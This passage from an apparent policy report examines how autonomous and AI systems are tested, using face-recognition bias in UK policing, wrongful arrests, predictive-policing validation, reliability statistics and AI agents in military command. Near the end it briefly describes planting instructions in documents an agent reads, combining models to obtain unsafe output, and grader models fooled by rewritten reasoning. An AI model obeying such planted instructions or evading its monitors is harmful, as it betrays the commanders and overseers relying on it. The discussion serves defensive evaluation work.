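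4. Simulate. A simulator can run thousands of approaches overnight, including some that are too dangerous to stage, such as a child falling out of a dinghy. Somebody has to verify and validate the simulator as well.
5. Hold field trials. The sailors who will supervise the boat use it on real water, at the end of a long watch and with the usual radio traffic, and their mistakes count in the result.
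6. Approve the boat for stated operating conditions. The approval names the software version, the settings, the type of harbour and the worst permitted weather.
7. Monitor it in use. Staff record failures and near misses, and test again when the software, the harbour or the intruders' tactics change.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives advice on testing military systems that act physically in the world with little or no human control. It excludes human decision aids that do not physically act, apparently including software such as Maven. It refers readers to a companion volume for the problems of testing AI itself.

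Many of the difficulties it lists begin at step 1, with requirements that are too broad, too narrow, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. Pentagon rules involve testers while officials are still writing the requirements, but according to the guidebook, testers have often had only a minimal part in this work for traditional systems. The guidebook says early involvement is much more important for autonomous systems, because engineers have to build the means of testing into the design. For example, unless the boat logs what its camera detected before each turn, a tester who watches it swerve cannot tell whether it detected a swimmer or a wave.

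The guidebook also distinguishes measures of performance, which testers use mainly for the AI component, from measures of effectiveness, which they use for the whole system on its mission. Suppose the boat's camera detects 95 per cent of intruders, the boat reaches 80 per cent of those in time, and the sailors respond correctly to 90 per cent of the ones it reaches. The navy then stops 68 per cent of intruders (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90). A better camera that detects 99 per cent raises this only to 71 per cent, so the navy cannot judge the whole system by the supplier's figure for the camera, even if that figure is accurate.

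According to the guidebook, responsibility for safety shifts from the user towards the designer, developer and tester when nobody steers. A sailor who cannot take over the steering depends on what the tester found and recorded. The guidebook also recommends replacing separate, sequential test stages with overlapping tests that continue after delivery. It quotes the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which calls for new tests after software changes and for monitoring that can reveal when a changed environment requires more testing.

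### A specification made of examples

Verification is most conclusive when people can write down the rule the software should follow. If a program must raise an alarm when a boat exceeds 40 knots, a tester can try 39.9, 40 and 40.1, read the line of code that compares the speeds, and be almost certain how the program will handle every other speed.

Nobody can write such a rule for "these two pictures show the same face" or "this is a fishing boat", so developers train a model on many labelled pictures, and those examples are most of its specification. Testers cannot check every possible picture. Even an image of ten by ten black or white dots has 2 to the power of 100 versions, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

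Testers estimate a model's error rate from new pictures. With enough pictures, they can verify that the model is right 99 per cent of the time on pictures like those in the test, but they cannot infer what it will do with other kinds. Checking that the test pictures resemble real use is part of validation, so verification and validation of a learned model overlap from the start. If the people who labelled the examples marked some fishing boats as patrol boats, a model that repeats the mistake still meets its specification.

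Engineers can still verify the ordinary software around a model. The guidebook's methods include code isolation, which separates critical from non-critical software, and runtime assurance, in which a simpler and more trusted component monitors the system and can override it. On the harbour boat, the runtime monitor might be a few lines of code that cut the engine whenever the radar detects anything within 20 metres. Engineers can check those lines thoroughly even if they cannot understand how the image model works, but the code protects a swimmer only if the radar detects that person.

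### Testing the face matcher

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known test of face-matching algorithms. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on large collections of photographs that the developers have not seen. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*, an algorithm from the French company Idemia scored 99.88 per cent in the mugshot category in early 2023, against 12 million faces. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had achieved top performance in the latest round of the one-to-many test, in which software searches a whole database for one face. This is the supplier's own account of its result, although NIST publishes the scores.

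A good NIST score is evidence about the algorithm. Science & Technology in Policing's *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) explains that London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police knew from NIST's work that their facial recognition algorithm performed well, but still commissioned the UK's National Physical Laboratory to test how it performed in police use. Those tests help to explain the Metropolitan Police's threshold of 0.64. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the laboratory found no false positives at 0.64 or above, while at 0.58 and 0.56 the system wrongly matched more black people than Asian or white people.

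The laboratory later tested the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. According to the *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, the database holds about 19 million photographs of people in custody, and police run around 25,000 searches a month. An officer typically searches with a picture of an unknown suspect from CCTV, a phone or a doorbell camera. The software returns the custody photographs that look most similar, a trained user compares the faces, and an investigating officer then compares them again.

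The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes its test of version 5.5 of this software, from the German company Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. It also used about 180,000 real custody photographs, divided evenly between men and women and between Asian, black and white people. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for volunteers in the test database and 3,914 for volunteers who were not in it.

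With no threshold, the right photograph came first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches for volunteers who were in the database. But without a threshold the software always returns its nearest candidates, even when the person is not in the database. The false positive rates below are the share of searches for a person not in the database that returned at least one wrong face.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
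|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At 0.80, a search for a black woman who was not in the database returned a wrong face about one time in ten, compared with one in 250 for a black man and one in a thousand for a white woman. The ratio of about 100 between black and white women is imprecise because the rate for white women is about as large as its own standard error, as one would expect if a single volunteer had triggered a false match. The large gap between the ethnic groups is not in serious doubt, since chance alone would produce a gap that size less than once in a thousand tests.

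The person at risk in such a search is usually the one whose custody photograph comes back, rather than the one in the CCTV picture. Most false candidates belong to the same group as the person in the picture, so the mix of people police search for also affects who is put at risk. The laboratory found that this mix can matter more than bias in the algorithm. It estimated that, at a threshold of 0.70 and with searches in proportion to arrests, black women would make up 9 per cent of the wrong top candidates, although they account for about 1 per cent of those arrests. The real share is probably lower, because the test database had as many black women as white men and the national one presumably does not.

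At a threshold of 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but its detection rate still differed between groups. It found 98 per cent of Asian volunteers, 91 per cent of white volunteers and 87 per cent of black volunteers. Police would probably prefer this imbalance to one in false positives, because a missed match leaves a crime unsolved but does not send officers after the wrong person.

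All these figures come from favourable conditions. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, with about 200 pixels between the eyes. Police sometimes upload blurred pictures or frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the test one, so it holds many more lookalikes. If each extra photograph added the same small chance of a false match, a rate of 2.7 per cent would rise to about 94 per cent. Poor pictures probably reduce false matches, because they tend to score lower against everyone. Police would have to test searches on their own images and database to find out which effect is stronger. The laboratory also left operators out of the test, so its results do not show how many wrong candidates they would reject.

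### What police did with the result

The Home Office published the results on 4 December 2025, more than a year after police chiefs learned of the bias. Its summary stated that, at the setting police use, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches if that person is in the database, and that the bias occurs "in a limited set of circumstances". On the laboratory's figures, the software reaches 99 per cent only at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where false positives are 2.7 per cent or more and unevenly distributed. The Home Office's 99 per cent figure therefore suggests that the bias occurred in normal use.

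In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report from National Police Chiefs' Council documents that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and the council ordered a higher match threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56 to 14 per cent. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* dates both the notice to chief constables and the reversal to November 2024. The Home Office and the council have refused to disclose the current threshold.

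Three quarters of the leads had disappeared, and whether that was a loss depends on how many of them were correct. On the laboratory's photographs, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removes only about 7 in 100 correct matches. If the same was true of police pictures, most of the lost leads would have been false, and forces were better off without them. But correct matches also score lower when the pictures are poor, so many of the lost leads may have been correct. The police could have found out through validation, by taking a sample of several hundred lost leads and following each until they knew whether it was the right person. The police inspectorate found in November 2026 that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance, which suggests that nobody had done such a study.

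Other bodies that might have asked for such a study did not know of the problem. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the regulator had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Two police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, said in a statement from their association, the APCC, that police appeared to have deployed the technology without adequate safeguards.

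The Home Office replied that safeguards had always been in place, requiring a trained user and an investigating officer to look at every potential match. It also asked the inspectorate to investigate and bought a new algorithm from Idemia, while the police reissued their existing training and guidance. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later versions of its software are more accurate and much less biased. According to *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, the current version is 5.9, while the national database was using 5.5. The laboratory's figures apply only to the version it tested.

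The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports that, on the same photographs, the new algorithm gave every correct match a score of at least 3,981 and no false match a score above 3,051. Any threshold between those scores gives no errors for any group. The only exception was a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were in the range typical of one person's photographs. The laboratory left those comparisons out of the false positive rates. At much lower thresholds false positives reappear, and at much higher ones the software misses black women more often than anyone else.

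This is strong evidence that the new algorithm is better than the old one. But when a model makes no mistakes on a test, the testers learn little about where it will fail. To find out, they would need a harder test, with worse pictures and a larger database. The Home Office planned an operational test for early 2026. In November 2026, Big Brother Watch complained that police were still using the old algorithm at biased settings.

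### From a face match to an arrest

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and daughters, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a poor-quality still from the shop's security video with his old driving-licence photograph. Police put that photograph in a line-up, and a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video picked Williams. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors later dropped the case.

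A line-up held after a face search mostly repeats the search's result rather than providing separate evidence. The software searches a huge collection for the person who looks most like the thief. Anyone who then compares that person with a few strangers is likely to pick him, whether or not he is guilty. The contractor had worked from the same video as the software, so her choice added almost no evidence.

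Detroit settled Williams's lawsuit in June 2024 by paying $300,000 and agreeing to new rules that a court can enforce for four years. Police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, or on a match followed directly by a line-up. They need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they put a matched photograph in a line-up. The settlement also required training, and a review of cases since 2017 in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The rules govern how police build a case and would be worth having even with a much better algorithm.

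In an invented example, police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, and 2.7 per cent of the searches return a wrong face, giving 270 false leads. If reviewers reject 80 per cent of these, 54 remain. If detectives then look for independent evidence, such as an alibi or the location of a phone, and this clears nine in ten, about five innocent people are left. If detectives skip that step, all 54 may face arrest. The software's test result is 2.7 per cent in both cases, so testing the software alone cannot show how many innocent people a force's procedures would expose to arrest.

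The two-person check that British police use, and that the Home Office relies on, has failed. In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. In *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, Wilding and Booth report that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton that day, but police held him for nearly ten hours. He said the man on the video looked about ten years younger and had no beard. His photograph was on the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out.

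Thames Valley Police denied that the arrest was unlawful and said it rested on the officers' own visual assessment after the match, not on racial profiling. This is a weak defence of the procedure, because it means that a person checked the match and still got it wrong. Volunteers in the experiment by Howard and colleagues were also more likely to judge that two faces matched when the pair was already labelled a match. According to Wilding and Booth, the force admitted to Choudhury that bias in the software might have led to his arrest. Monitoring in use depends on reports of such cases, but one of the force's officers saw no need to raise this one for wider organisational learning, since others were already reviewing the technology.

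The inspectorate, HMICFRS, also warns in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* that some less experienced investigators did not understand that they must corroborate a potential match through further enquiries. In a Home Office survey of 779 database users, roughly a third did not know that a face match does not meet the legal standard for identification evidence, and nearly two-thirds could not recall any facial recognition training in the past year. Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, so the shares among all eligible users may differ. In *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025), the College of Policing, which trains users of the database, lists the stage of practice of one force's method as "Untested".

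No official count of wrongful arrests after face matches appears to exist in either country. The Washington Post had found at least eight in the United States by January 2025, and that August The New York Times reported the wrongful arrest of another man, Trevis Williams of New York. Choudhury's arrest is one of at least three in Britain. South Wales Police paid damages in January 2026 to a black man they had held for 13 hours, and Big Brother Watch's *Man hauled to court after facial recognition mistook him for someone else* (2026) describes a roofer who spent 24 hours in custody after an arrest at a live facial recognition deployment. That makes at least 12 known cases in the two countries, and the true number is almost certainly higher because suspects do not always learn that software picked them out.

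As late as November 2025, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database. The inspectorate could not establish whether bias in the algorithm had contributed to any. Nobody can calculate the real error rate while forces do not record what happens after a match, so a handful of known errors in more than 300,000 searches a year would not show that the rate is low.

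### Checking forecasts after the sale

A buyer or an outsider can still validate a system after deployment if the system stores its predictions. In 2023, the US news organisation The Markup did this with 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica, formerly called PredPol, had made for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey, between February and December 2018. Each prediction named a type of crime, a place and a time. Reporters compared the predictions with the crimes later reported to the police.

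Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime of the right type, a success rate below half a per cent. The rate was 0.6 per cent for robberies and aggravated assaults and 0.1 per cent for burglaries. The reporters used only predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so patrols could not have deterred the predicted crimes. Some crimes probably went unreported, but unreported crime would have to be many times more common than reported crime for the true success rate to be high.

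A defender of the product could answer that crime is rare in any one square on any one shift, so even a good forecast will usually be wrong. In a town of 700 squares, with three shifts a day and one burglary every two days, a square picked at random has a burglary on about 0.024 per cent of shifts. A forecast that is right 0.1 per cent of the time is about four times as accurate as chance, but officers following it would still visit about 1,000 squares for each burglary it predicted correctly. Beating chance is also a low standard for a product that costs money. A fairer comparison would be with an analyst who marks the squares that had the most burglaries last year.

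The Plainfield software might have passed verification, since it presumably produced its boxes on time, in the right format and from the crimes it was supposed to use. It failed validation for an even simpler reason than its low hit rate. A police captain told The Markup that officers had hardly used the forecasts, if at all, and the department dropped the product. The software's maker, Geolitica, closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, which makes the ShotSpotter gunshot sensors, hired Geolitica's engineers, moved to acquire its technology and offered its customers a SoundThinking patrol-planning product. The Plainfield figures do not apply to that product, so a force that buys it has to keep the new forecasts and check them against later crimes.

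## Why testing matters more and becomes harder as systems grow

Reporters could check the Plainfield forecasts against a single list of crimes, but nobody can check a system as large as Maven that way. Yet Maven's users need test results more than Plainfield's police did, because they have little chance of understanding the whole system any other way.

### The argument from growth

The case for giving testing more weight as systems grow runs as follows:

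1. A larger system has more possible states, and more interactions between its parts, than anyone can inspect.
2. People therefore have to rely on evidence of how it behaves, because they cannot work that out from the design.
3. An error in a larger system affects more decisions before anybody corrects it.
4. So testing has to supply more of the justification for using the system, and a poor test does more damage.

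The number of possible interactions in a system grows faster than the number of parts. A system of *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five components have 10 pairs and 50 have 1,225. Engineers can limit this growth by dividing the system into groups. If 50 components are split into five groups of ten, and each group communicates with the others through only one member, 235 pairs remain. A well-divided large system can be easier to check than a small tangled one. The argument about growth applies most strongly where every part can affect every other, for instance because they all read from the same database.

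Engineers can sometimes go beyond observing a system's behaviour and prove that a short piece of code will never do a certain thing, which is stronger evidence than any number of successful trials. They can't do this for a skill that a model learned from examples, such as recognising a school.

One error can spread far in a connected system. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo report in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that a zero in a single database field on the USS *Yorktown*, a US Navy ship, caused the software to divide by zero, which crashed the local network and disabled the entire ship.

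Errors can also spread without a crash. If 100 analysts each misjudge 1 per cent of buildings, and a model also misjudges 1 per cent, the average number of mistakes is the same whether the analysts work alone or all follow the model. But analysts working alone will mostly misjudge different buildings, so a colleague can correct them, whereas analysts who follow the model will all misjudge the same ones.

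Growth does have one advantage, because a widely used system produces more evidence and a single correction fixes it for everyone. This works only if someone records how each case turned out, which British police forces generally did not do after face matches.

### More combinations than anyone can try

Suppose ten conditions, such as light, rain, season, terrain and camera height, affect how well a model detects vehicles in drone video, and each has five levels. That makes 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, combinations. Testing them all at one a minute, day and night, would take more than 18 years. An eleventh condition with five levels would raise that to about 93 years.

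Real systems face far more than ten conditions. The Department of Defense guidebook lists dozens of factors for an autonomous system, from sun angle and wildlife to the enemy's actions and the number of friendly units nearby, and puts the possible combinations in the billions to trillions. Testers therefore have to test a sample of the combinations and infer how the system would behave in the rest.

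### How many clean trials are enough?

If a system fails in a share *p* of cases and the trials are independent, the chance that *n* trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* trials without a failure, testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

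Three hundred trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 100, but a claim of fewer than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If one of those 30,000 trials fails, the testers can claim only a rate below about 1 in 6,300. They would then need roughly 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure, to get back to 1 in 10,000.

The more a system is used, the more trials its testers need. If it makes *N* decisions a year and its owners want to average less than one failure a year, its failure rate must be below 1/*N*. Showing this takes 3*N* trials without a failure, equivalent to three years of ordinary use. British police run about 300,000 searches of their national face database a year, so this standard would require 900,000 trials without a failure. The National Physical Laboratory ran 7,427 searches when it tested the software.

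Engineers demand that standard of systems whose failure could kill everyone on board, though few people would demand it of a face search, where an investigator can still reject a wrong candidate. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a typical requirement for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy would run for about 1.14 million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take about 114 years to produce one failure, on average.

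Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had dropped each time engineers removed a bug. Engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Testing becomes more feasible when a system makes decisions rarely and testers can run it quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's figure of 1.14 million years applies to software that handles ten inputs a second, while the same calculation gives 16 days for software that handles one input a month. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to run each test, and that someone must also check whether each answer was right. If a targeting officer needs five minutes to judge a trial, judging 30,000 trials will take 2,500 hours.

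Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that only relatively modest claims about reliability are scientifically justified. But modest levels are often worth measuring. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Standards are therefore unlikely to require a number, and he worries that developers who merely follow a standard will miss chances to reduce risk. A police force can measure whether a face search goes wrong less than once in 100 times, but it should be suspicious of a supplier who claims an error rate of one in a billion.

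### What breaks the calculation

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use. If 29,700 of 30,000 clean trials took place in clear weather and 300 in snow, the testers have good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 10,000 in clear weather, but only that it is below 1 in 100 in snow. A unit that spends half its time in snow could face a failure rate as high as about 1 in 200.

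Repeating similar trials adds less evidence than it seems to. A tester who runs 300 scenarios 100 times each has 30,000 results, but if the software always responds to a scenario in the same way, they provide no more evidence than 300 results would. The National Physical Laboratory's 3,513 searches for people in the test database involved 401 volunteers, about nine searches each, so the effective sample for estimating how many people the software fails to recognise is closer to 401.

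Failures can also depend on one another, which weakens the common safeguard of having several programs check each other. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each version is wrong one time in a million and their mistakes are independent, two or more will be wrong together about three times in a trillion. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programmers wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent.

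Testing also cannot easily establish that such mistakes are independent. Butler and Finelli give an example in which joint failures happen hundreds of times more often than they would if the mistakes were independent, yet a tester would probably run the system for 100 years without seeing one.

An enemy who adapts can make a low failure rate irrelevant. If a camouflage pattern that makes an image model fail turns up by chance in one picture in a million, ordinary tests will almost certainly miss it. An enemy who discovers the pattern can paint it on every vehicle, and the model will then fail on nearly all of them.

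Finally, an update changes the system that people tested. At 1,000 trials a day, 30,000 trials take 30 days. If the developer updates the software every fortnight, no version gets more than 14,000 trials, which support a claimed failure rate of about 1 in 4,700. Testers can reuse some old results if they can show that the update didn't change the relevant code. Retraining a model may change its response to any picture, so they can reuse far fewer results.

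### Covering the combinations that matter

Combinatorial testing makes the number of combinations manageable by relying on evidence from past failures that most software faults need only one or two conditions to trigger them. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of a microwave oven whose controller fails when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. The other settings make no difference, so any test that includes those two will expose the fault.

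Each test sets every condition at once, so it covers many small combinations. With ten conditions, one test covers 45 pairs. If each condition has five levels, there are 1,125 pairs of values to cover, so 25 tests would be enough if no pair were repeated. Covering every group of four values would take at least 625 tests (5⁴). Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the practical number may be two or three times the minimum, which would still be fewer than 2,000 tests, compared with 9.8 million to test every possible combination.

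The evidence for this pattern comes from real products. Of 342 medical device recalls caused by software in US regulators' files, 109 had enough detail for analysis. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97 per cent of these faults, and the most complicated fault needed four conditions to occur together. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, no fault needed more than six conditions. NIST (2016) reported that neither its own researchers nor anyone else had found a failure that involved more than six.

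These figures may overstate how well the method works, because they cover only failures that somebody noticed and explained. The 233 recalls without enough detail could include the most unusual faults. The method also had mixed results on software that plans its own actions. In tests of the planner on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, pairs of inputs exposed over 80 per cent of some kinds of planning flaw but only about half of the bugs in the software's engine and interfaces. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee finding every defect.

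It is weaker still for learned models. Testers can sort pictures by weather, angle and distance, but the model may be responding to something they didn't list, like the snow behind the husky. A model may also fail only some of the time under a bad combination of conditions. If it fails in 5 per cent of such cases, one test will probably miss the problem, and testers need 59 varied trials of that combination for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure.

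Even so, the method helps the person who approves a system. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* describes how to measure the share of combinations that a set of tests has covered. An officer learns more from hearing that the tests covered every pair but only a third of the groups of four than from hearing that the system passed 2,000 tests.

### Simulators, narrower uses and monitors

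Simulation can test far more scenarios than field trials, but less accurately. The Department of Defense guidebook says simulators can run trillions of scenarios only because they simplify, while realistic trials are slow and expensive. It recommends alternating between them. Testers simulate a wide range of conditions, set aside those in which the system always succeeds or always fails, and use field trials for the uncertain cases. If the field results differ from the simulated ones, engineers correct the simulator and run the simulations again. This approach saves a great deal of money, but a simulator cannot reveal a danger that nobody built into it, and field trials chosen with its help may miss the same danger.

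Approving a system for a narrower range of operating conditions reduces the number of combinations to test. With two levels instead of five for each of the ten conditions, there are 1,024 combinations, which would take 17 hours to try at one a minute. However, units then have to stop using the system when conditions move outside the approved range, perhaps in the middle of an operation. An enemy who learns that the approval excludes snow also has a reason to wait for snow.

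An independent run-time monitor, like the radar rule that stops the harbour boat near a swimmer, can reduce the testing needed. Suppose the steering software acts unsafely in 1 case in 1,000, and the monitor misses 1 unsafe action in 100. Together they fail in 1 case in 100,000. Showing that failure rate by testing the complete boat would take about 300,000 trials without a failure, while testing the two parts separately would take about 3,000 ordinary trials and 300 staged unsafe actions. The guidebook accepts weaker evidence about the main software when a validated monitor is on board.

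The saving disappears if the software and the monitor fail for the same reason, such as a broken radar. The guidebook also warns that engineers find it hard to define the boundary between safe and unsafe, and that the monitor itself needs verification and validation. A monitor can apply a boundary such as "within 20 metres of a swimmer", but it cannot detect that a building is no longer a barracks if it has only the old target record.

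Staged release gathers evidence from real use while few people are at risk. A police force could try a new face matcher at one station and investigate every result. After 300 searches without a wrong lead, it would have reason to extend the trial to ten stations, and after 3,000 to the whole force. Each stage can reveal only failures common enough to occur during it, and the people searched for at the first station bear more of the risk. An armed force that suddenly goes to war may skip the stages.

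Retesting after a change may only require running stored pictures through the software overnight, or it may require sending sailors back to sea. Agencies therefore reserve the more demanding tests for large changes, but a small change can have a large effect. According to the National Physical Laboratory's figures, lowering the threshold of the police face search from 0.80 to 0.70 multiplies false positives by 12, without any change to the code.

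### AI agents in command systems

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose its own steps towards a goal, such as which database to search or which tool to run. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

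Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether existing methods can support promises of this kind. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and identified eight assumptions behind them, including that repeated trials are independent and that a result stays valid until somebody declares a change. They concluded that agents weaken all eight, reasoning from how agents work rather than from tests of a command system.

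Agents add still more cases to test, because testers have to judge the route an agent takes as well as its answer. An agent with five options at each of ten steps has 9,765,625 possible routes. Small errors also accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will get a 20-step task entirely right about 82 per cent of the time, if errors are independent and nothing corrects them.

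In one of the researchers' invented scenarios, a system recommends moving two units. One is a maintenance unit that is changing depots. The other protects the main force, and moving it would leave that force exposed an hour before it attacks. A tester who sorts recommendations by type would group the two moves together and might check only the harmless one.

Agents can also change without an update. In another scenario, a system maintains a picture of the surrounding sea as one naval officer hands over to the next. It carries forward its own inferences along with the sightings, without marking which is which. After a month it may behave differently from the system that passed its tests, but nobody orders a new test because the version number is the same. Freezing its memory would keep the test result valid, but the system could then no longer update its picture of the sea, which is its purpose.

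The text an agent reads can also change its behaviour. A language model may treat a sentence in a retrieved document as an instruction, so an enemy who plants an instruction in a report could redirect an agent that passed every test on clean documents.

Agents that work together can fail even if each one does its job. Three agents might make sound plans for supplies, strikes and reconnaissance, but assume that the same unit is in different places. Staff officers used to discover such conflicts when they talked to each other. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe output less than 3 per cent of the time from either of two models alone, but 43 per cent of the time by using them together. The experiment involved a deliberate attack and did not test a command system, but it is a good reason to distrust safety tests of single agents.

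Adding a third agent to check the other two may not help much if all three use the same language model. They would be less independent than Knight and Leveson's programmers, who wrote their versions separately. Richard and colleagues warn that groups of agents built on one or two models can fail together for the same reason, and recommend buying from different suppliers.

A human staff has most of these faults too. Officers remember things, change their priorities, misread reports and pass on mistakes in ordinary language, and no army puts a staff through 30,000 trials, so it is fair to object to any demand for near-perfect evidence about agents. But armies have long experience of how officers fail and give each one limited authority, and officers differ from one another more than copies of a model do. A staff also works slowly enough for people to notice many of its mistakes before anyone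 acts on them, whereas agents appeal to commanders largely because they are faster.

Richard and colleagues think testers can still support narrower claims. An assurance case consists of a claim, some evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim in real use. For agents, they consider the argument the weakest part. No available evidence would justify "the planning system is safe". Testers have a much better chance of justifying "this agent cannot change a unit's orders without an officer's authorisation", because a separate program can check each action before it happens and block any that break the rule. Such a program can confirm that an officer approved the order, but not that the recommendation was sensible.

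### Which methods have a record

Most of these methods have a record somewhere, but seldom in the systems where armed forces now want to use them.

| Method | Where people have used or studied it | Position for AI agents in command |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorial testing | Spacecraft planning software; past faults in medical devices, a browser and a web server | Nobody has shown that few conditions cause agents' failures |
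| Declared operating conditions | Automated driving | Proposed, though a battlefield is harder to describe in advance than a road |
| Advance approval for a limited range of updates | US guidance on medical devices | Proposed |
| Rules that block an agent's actions | Research tests, including some on add-ons that companies have deployed | No validation in command systems |
| A frozen copy that receives the same inputs, to reveal how far the working system has drifted | No fielded example cited | Proposed |
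| Separate agents that check each handover | A research design | Proposed |

The Pentagon's guidebook advises using simulation and run-time monitors, but it does not cover decision aids. An armed force therefore cannot assume that a monitor designed to stop a boat will work for an agent that recommends targets.

Richard and colleagues note that many of the newer methods exist only as preprints, which have not yet been peer reviewed. Some look fragile. For example, researchers have tried using language models to grade an agent's work, which would save thousands of hours of human judgement. But when they rewrote the agent's stated reasoning and left its actions the same, the graders' false positive rate rose by as much as 90 per cent. Companies that build the models also have trouble with their own tests. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed failures in their programmes for evaluating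 cyber capabilities.

Classified programmes may have gone further than public documents show. One person the researchers interviewed described work on logging every tool an agent uses and checking the log against preset rules. The interviewee said engineers had to balance the speed of these checks against their accuracy and cost.

Nobody has yet established how much an agent's behaviour can change before an old test result stops being valid. Richard and colleagues propose that evidence should expire under defined conditions and that somebody should be responsible for the uncertainty that remains. As with target records, an expiry date would help only if it suspended the system's use until someone renewed the result.

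## How opaque models complicate assurance in screening and policing

When no test covers a case, an engineer would normally read the program to find out what it will do. Many systems that screen travellers or rank suspects do not allow this. A model is opaque when its users cannot follow how it gets from input to output, and the remedy depends on why they cannot.

### Secrecy, lack of expertise and complexity

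Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scores. A company or state may keep the system secret. The people it affects may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. The way machine learning works and the scale at which people use it may also prevent even the developers from following the model.

Suppose an airport system flags a woman who paid cash for a one-way ticket two days before her flight. If the system applied a secret rule about late cash bookings, the analyst who wrote the rule could easily explain the flag, but the passenger would never hear the explanation. If the agency gave her the code, she would need a programmer to read it. If the flag came from a neural network with ten million learned weights, the agency could publish all of them and no programmer could tell from them why she was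 flagged.

| Source of opacity | Finding the cause of an error | Predicting untested cases | Contesting one result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | The developer may be able to, outsiders cannot | The developer may be able to, outsiders cannot | Very hard until a court or regulator orders disclosure |
| Lack of expertise | Possible with an expert's help | Possible with an expert's help | Depends on whether the person can get an expert |
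| Complexity of the model | Hard for everybody, including the developer | Only statistically, for cases like those in the test | The person can dispute the facts and the outcome, but hardly the reasoning |

Disclosure removes only the first of these, secrecy. If an agency publishes its neural network, the traveller is still not much better informed.

Keeping the rule about cash secret is also defensible, because a smuggler who knew it would pay by card. That does not justify withholding how often the rule flags innocent people, since a smuggler cannot use an error rate to avoid detection.

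### Testing a model without opening it

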